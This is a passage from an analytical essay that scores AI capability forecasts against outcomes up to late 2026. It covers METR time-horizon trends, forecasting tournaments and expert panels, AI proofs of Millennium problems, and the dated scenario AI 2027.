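| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours (under 2 working weeks) |
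| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 254 hours (about 6 weeks) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,570 hours (about 39 weeks) |

All three rows describe the same models and the same tasks. News reports sometimes mix up the rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the recent rate but much faster than the rate METR first published.

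A longer period of data gives a more precise estimate of a trend's rate, but that rate may be out of date. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, if a forecaster uses two years of data to forecast two years ahead, half the error variance comes from not knowing the true rate. With seven years of data, the share is 22%. These figures are rough because AI models don't appear at regular intervals. But a line fitted from 2019 assumes that progress is still driven by what drove it at the time of GPT-2, and AI companies have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which is especially effective for tasks a computer can check.

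The estimated rate has changed a good deal as METR has revised its tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two earlier models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In March 2026, it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

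Errors in the human times matter less to the trend. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about these times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size moves the date of any milestone by only about five months. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would affect the slope, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

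The statistician William Fithian found another problem, in how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 therefore probably reflects the choice of scale. Models also needed larger gains in ability to keep up the pace once they had passed thirty minutes.

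### Running out of tasks

Any benchmark with a maximum score eventually stops measuring progress. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, so the differences between their scores may be noise. Someone who extended the MMLU trend would conclude that AI had stopped improving.

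A time horizon has no maximum, but measuring one requires tasks that the best models fail. The estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 already had a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes, because so few tasks were long enough to show the limit of its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The forecasts in the table above all pass 16 hours well before the two years are up, so METR could not have determined which was right with its existing tasks.

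Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time, since one attempt at a one-month task costs a month of a professional's salary. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). New tasks can extend a trend, but they also change what it measures, as METR's January revision did on a smaller scale.

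### A change of pace

The pace of AI progress can also change, and forecasters may not find out until much later. In November 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, on an internal index of test scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators thought AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. The public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached that conclusion.

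The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on newer models that Anthropic was using internally. The two readings soon lead to very different forecasts, because a single jump raises the trend line once, while a steeper slope takes it further above the old trend every month.

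Cotra also considers an acceleration that feeds on itself, which on a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That forecast extrapolates from a single change in the trend. But Cotra notes that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. I think the doubled pace is fairly good evidence about the next few months, but weak evidence about whether the pace will double again.

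### What the measure leaves out

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but much real work has neither. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures on AI agents' work inside Google and figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the benchmark method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the horizon observed at OpenAI was about 12 minutes.

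Naam's comparison has weaknesses. METR had not measured most of these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, which adds a second source of error. Some real requests are also impossible to complete. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will look very short even if it is highly capable. These problems could account for part of the gap, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and METR's own results also suggest a gap. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

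The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If ability at these tasks improves at the same rate as coding, the horizon trend still gives the right pace but overstates the level. If it improves more slowly, the trend will become less informative about research as a whole each year. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, which slightly favours the first possibility.

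### From a trend to its effects

A correct forecast of a measured quantity can still lead to a wrong forecast of what people care about. For example, the price of solar panels has fallen enormously, but a solar power station also needs land, wiring and labour, whose costs have fallen more slowly. If panels make up half the cost of a station and get 90% cheaper while everything else stays the same, the station gets only 45% cheaper.

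AI has already produced a clear case of this. In early 2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly an hour and the trend was rising steeply, METR ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. Later models seem to speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts the trial's design. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the measured gain is probably too low.

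METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do any job for a day. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, and these people are slower than an employee who knows the project. The tasks also come from only a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

To predict an effect from the horizon, a forecaster has to decide what length is enough, which the trend doesn't show. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's data to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This was partly because he shortened his estimate of the doubling time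 from 5.5 months to 4, and partly because a new model impressed him and he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. On a simple exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon brings the date forward by about six months without any new measurement of the trend.

By August the group saw this as a serious flaw. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that companies could do without human engineers once uplift reaches about 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a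 date of May 2028.

Uplift is much closer to what the group wants to predict, but nobody has measured it well. Estimates from METR's later trial ran from 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought they were too low. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. Starting the forecast from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. The group is somewhat encouraged that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue give similar dates. I find the agreement less reassuring, because the same three people chose the inputs for every forecast.

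Even an accurate forecast of uplift would not show how much faster AI itself will improve, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that Cotra uses, labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If all research work became 20 times as fast and computing power stayed the same, discoveries would come about 4.5 times as fast. Coding is only part of that work, so a 20-fold uplift in coding alone would speed up discovery by less.

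## Forecasts of AI progress from 2022 to 2026, scored

The AI Futures Project's dates for automated coding are still more than a year away, so nobody can score them yet. But since 2022 forecasters have made many shorter-range predictions about AI, covering benchmark scores, company revenue, jobs and famous problems in mathematics, and a good number have resolved.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in relevant fields, forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 along with many nearer events. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read the reasoning of another team that had answered the same questions. According to *Results from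 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, but four months of paid argument barely changed either group's views.

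By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The two groups were almost equally accurate on these. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

Individuals in both groups did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend, but taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", and no evidence that they beat the trend. On these questions, extending the trend from the available data would have been about as accurate as the best combination of the 169 participants' forecasts.

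### Four surprises about AI

The two groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. Language models did much better than either group expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (the multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). AI systems then won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to these outcomes.

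| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one set of forecasts over another. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. The superforecasters would then have given about one chance in 32,000 to all four happening and the experts about one in 500, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started with even odds on which group to trust about AI would end up more than 98% sure it was the experts.

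But the outcomes were far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised all three benchmark scores and helped with the Olympiad. Anyone who misjudged the pace of those advances in 2022 was likely to get all four forecasts wrong.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose both groups agreed that each outcome had an even chance if language models improved quickly, and no chance otherwise. The experts' average of 24.6% would then imply a 49% chance of quick improvement, and the superforecasters' 9.7% a 19% chance. All four outcomes would happen in one-sixteenth of the quick cases, so the chance of all four would be 3.1% for the experts and 1.2% for the superforecasters. The ratio is about 2.5, no higher than the average for a single question, because the groups disagree only about the chance of quick improvement. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, since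 each result also had causes of its own, but it must be much closer to 2.5 than to 65. At 2.5 to 1, someone who began with even odds would be only 71% sure.

The forecasts about climate technology are another reason to doubt that the experts weighed the evidence on AI better than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology.

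The institute also checked whether accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with views of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which may help explain this result. If two camps give similar answers to the near-term questions, the near-term results can't show which camp is right.

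The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The outcome may show more clearly which group forecast better. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

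### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The first section gave its forecast of AI-assisted work hours. LEAP's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. The mix of experts matters when people quote "the experts". Of the 277 experts who answered the second survey, 97 worked at policy think tanks and 57 in industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). But Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the kinds of expert.

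Panellists answer a new survey each month and explain their forecasts in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents spent on theirs. Even so, the experts disagreed widely, and their disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

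On the broadest question, the overall pace of AI, the first report gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a "slow" one. Readers objected that the survey had asked how panellists would judge the situation in 2030 rather than what it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account, as noted in a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely the panel thought rapid progress was.

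In April and May 2026, the panel again answered one of its first questions, which asked how much AI will matter by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which brought it close to the experts'.

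The same survey included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These forecasts can't be scored for years, unlike the panel's nearer-term ones.

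### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

The table compares some LEAP forecasts with outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
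| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% within weeks of the survey |
| Task time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level more than three years early. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%.

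The forecast of 14% on the hard coding problems was much too low, but the miss is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 of these problems, so each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points. The forecast amounted to about two problems solved by any one model, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though never more than one each.

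The time horizon forecasts show more clearly how the panel went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, the three rates METR had reported in January would have given the following forecasts.

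| Trend used | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already in the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. Whatever their reasons, the panellists gave a median answer close to what the oldest trend would have given, and the newer trends were already public.

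Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and joined the panel in August 2025, describes two mistakes behind his early forecasts. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. When a score is low and progress is exponential, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who saw the score rise two points, from 2% to 4%, and expects the same rise from 10% will therefore forecast 12%, when the exponential trend would give 20%.

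A different group did better on benchmarks. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast five AI scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, where they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13 (1 is a human expert's score). Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and for simple computer tasks (60%, against 72.6%). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88%, against 80.9%).

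Most of these people worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half scored about the same as those who expected such machines later, who were slightly but not significantly ahead. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-run view was right.

The AI Digest group's largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based partly on out-of-date figures from August 2024. The true value at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed only about a fifth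 of the error. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which hardly anyone extending a past trend would have predicted.

An analyst at Open Philanthropy had also found that benchmark progress outpaced the forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament, even though that one offered cash prizes. People have now underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in several separate exercises, so forecasters should correct for this. The AI Digest results suggest they can, at least when forecasting a year ahead.

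### Famous mathematical problems

Almost nobody foresaw how soon AI would solve famous open problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another.

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
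| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps to, by 2040 | 60% |
| Todd | The same event by December 2027 | 7% |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |

The first row comes from AI Impacts' survey of that year, as Todd reports it, and the last row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). A quarter of the LEAP experts gave the event more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

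On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal AI system had proved that the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and spins faster until the equations produce a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

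OpenAI had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. It set a new model to work on all six that remained. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, and they had the proof after about 88 hours. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). So within days the model had surprised even the people working with it, who knew more about it than any outside forecaster could.

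Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams also reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

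Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, which settled the question more clearly than most forecasts about AI can be settled. They established that Lean's shared library already stated the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in it.

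Whether the forecasts in the table have resolved still depends on their wording. The LEAP question requires only substantial help from AI, which both proofs clearly involved. The Metaculus question requires a journal to publish the proof, which can take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process for awarding the prize is "deliberately unhurried".

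Metaculus also requires the AI to have worked independently. The Riemann proof may fail that test because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. OpenAI's agents found their proof themselves, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after it had heard about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

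The LEAP panel's median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable. The quarter of experts below 30% score 0.49 or worse, and the quarter above 81% score less than 0.04. But these scores ignore timing. A panellist who expected the solution in 2039 and one who expected it in 2026 could both have answered 60%. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% in any one year, and the solution came in the first year. On that assumption, the result was a large surprise. Todd's forecast of 7% by December 2027 was lower still, since a 6% yearly chance would give about 13% over the two years and a few months it covered.

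Base rates would not have helped. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, there was a 46% chance that someone would solve another by 2040, with or without AI. The panel's 60% already assumed that AI would speed things up.

Rising FrontierMath scores correctly indicated the direction of progress, but nobody knew what score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem. Todd writes that he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. That was reasonable in 2025, because no benchmark of solved problems could have measured the gap.

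### Forecasts that were not too slow

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there have been none. "No change" was a good forecast here, as it was for many questions in the 2022 tournament. But the lack of large economic effects so far is weak evidence about 2030, because people who expect a sudden acceleration and people who expect decades of gradual change could both have predicted it.

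The AI Digest group overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some of them had thought job losses would push the figure above 5%.

Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Use grew faster than they expected, but it had no visible effect on total output.

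The same forecasters could therefore underestimate how quickly AI capabilities would improve, underestimate revenue growth by much more, and still be right that the economy as a whole would barely change. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects badly partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. That seems likely to explain why forecasters misjudged public concern. It explains their revenue error less well, since they had several years of figures and the growth rate itself jumped.

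### Todd's ranking

Todd's October 2026 comparison, which covered 18 months and found AI experts more accurate than superforecasters, also included the general public, company leaders and Todd himself. The public and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd ranks his own forecasts above most of the others. Of his five formal predictions, three outcomes fell within his stated range and two came much sooner than he forecast. One of those two was his prediction that the FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which it had passed by the end of 2025.

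His forecast for the time horizon was better. He predicted that it would reach six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, when most people said three, and in October he thought this forecast was on track. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high, though he expected the result to fall within his range. He also considers AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, one of the more accurate forecasts.

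The ranking depends a good deal on the period. AI moved faster than most people expected throughout those 18 months, so whoever predicted the most progress usually came closest. If progress had stalled in 2025, the ranking would have been nearly reversed. Like the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament, the benchmark results share a cause, so a dozen misses in one direction may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

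Todd also chose which questions to compare, starting from an article in which he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He acknowledges his own errors, and several of the comparisons use LEAP questions that the institute had fixed in advance. But the company leaders made public statements of their own choosing instead of answering those questions, so their ranking is based on a looser comparison than the others'.

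### What company leaders predicted

A stricter grader gives prominent people much lower marks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. One came true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. One of the four misses was a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The other three came from company leaders:

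- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are the most likely to fail, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. The grading also involves judgment. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, which no outcome could strictly refute. Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code is counted, because a company that builds coding agents will reach 90% long before the average bank does.

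The site and Todd disagree partly because they treat late predictions differently. The site marks a prediction wrong if it hasn't come true by its date. Todd writes that he would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take between six and 18. By that rule, Amodei's prediction could come true as late as September 2026 and still count as roughly right. Todd's grading is suitable for a reader who wants to know what is coming, but someone who has to plan for a particular year is better served by the site's.

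In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who correctly predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that came in 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But like the Microsoft memos of the 1990s, Schmidt's forecast comes to mind because it turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence of how well executives forecast in general.

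It is too early to score the leaders' most important predictions. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, decades before the LEAP panel's median date for AGI. Todd's correction can't settle this disagreement, because he derived it from claims about the next few months. Applying it anyway would change a 2025 prediction of superhuman AI by 2029 to a range from 2029 to 2037, which is still well before 2050.

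## Dated scenarios: the case of AI 2027

A dated scenario is a story about the future that gives specific dates and quantities, so readers can grade it afterwards. Unlike the single-sentence predictions that company leaders usually make, it also describes how the world gets from one stage to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo has written two well-known dated scenarios. He wrote the first in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and published the second, AI 2027, with four co-authors in April 2025, after leaving a research job at OpenAI.

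### A story written one year at a time

For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual way of writing a story, which is to choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. He admitted making up many details to keep the story concrete and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

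Kokotajlo went back over the story year by year in an interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Year in the story | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers huge training costs within about a year | Largely right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
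| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | Companies make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
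| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable work, with no visible effect on world GDP | Right so far |

This is an impressive record for five years of fast change. Kokotajlo says he reasoned from the technology that already existed to the obvious next step, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He was less accurate about how the changes would happen. He expected companies to create AI agents by training language models on games, but the companies used mathematics, coding and web research.

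His largest error was about propaganda, which fills much of the story for 2024 and 2026. In 2021 technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to influence political debate. He assumed they would do so more and more, with the help of AI, but several changed course. He also thinks the propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, which would make that part of the story very hard to grade.

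The grading was lenient in places. Kokotajlo gives himself credit because the story had no self-driving cars, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix when he wrote it. The story also refers in passing to Kamala Harris's election as president in 2024, an error nobody mentioned.

Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a 2021 story of their own that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The challenge is fair, and a collection of such stories would have been a good baseline. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of his story other well-informed people already expected.

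### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo used the same method for *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a possible crisis, and got comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores.

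The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI systems to improve the next. The last column of the table shows how fast the company's algorithms improve compared with what its staff could achieve without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assists researchers | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | AI is almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
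| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: better, faster and cheaper than the best human at coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 times, and 50 by September |
| November 2027 | AI vastly better than the best human at AI research | Not stated |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: AI much better than the best human at every mental task | Not stated |

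In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because the coders have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Overall progress speeds up less, since about half of it comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual rate. In June algorithms improve ten times as fast, and overall progress is about five times as fast.

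Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated each stage by estimating how long people would need to reach it from the previous one without AI, then adjusting for AI's help. A reader who defended the argument on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggested that people might need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In the scenario this takes five months, so research has to go 12 times as fast on average, which fits the rise in its speed-up from 4 to 25 times. If people would need 15 years, the same step would take 15 months at that average speed.

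No one has measured any of these inputs, and AI 2027 describes its forecast as much more speculative after 2026. It says the changes it places in 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that its authors expected superintelligence in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%, and there is a 74% chance that the event won't have happened by the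 end of 2027.

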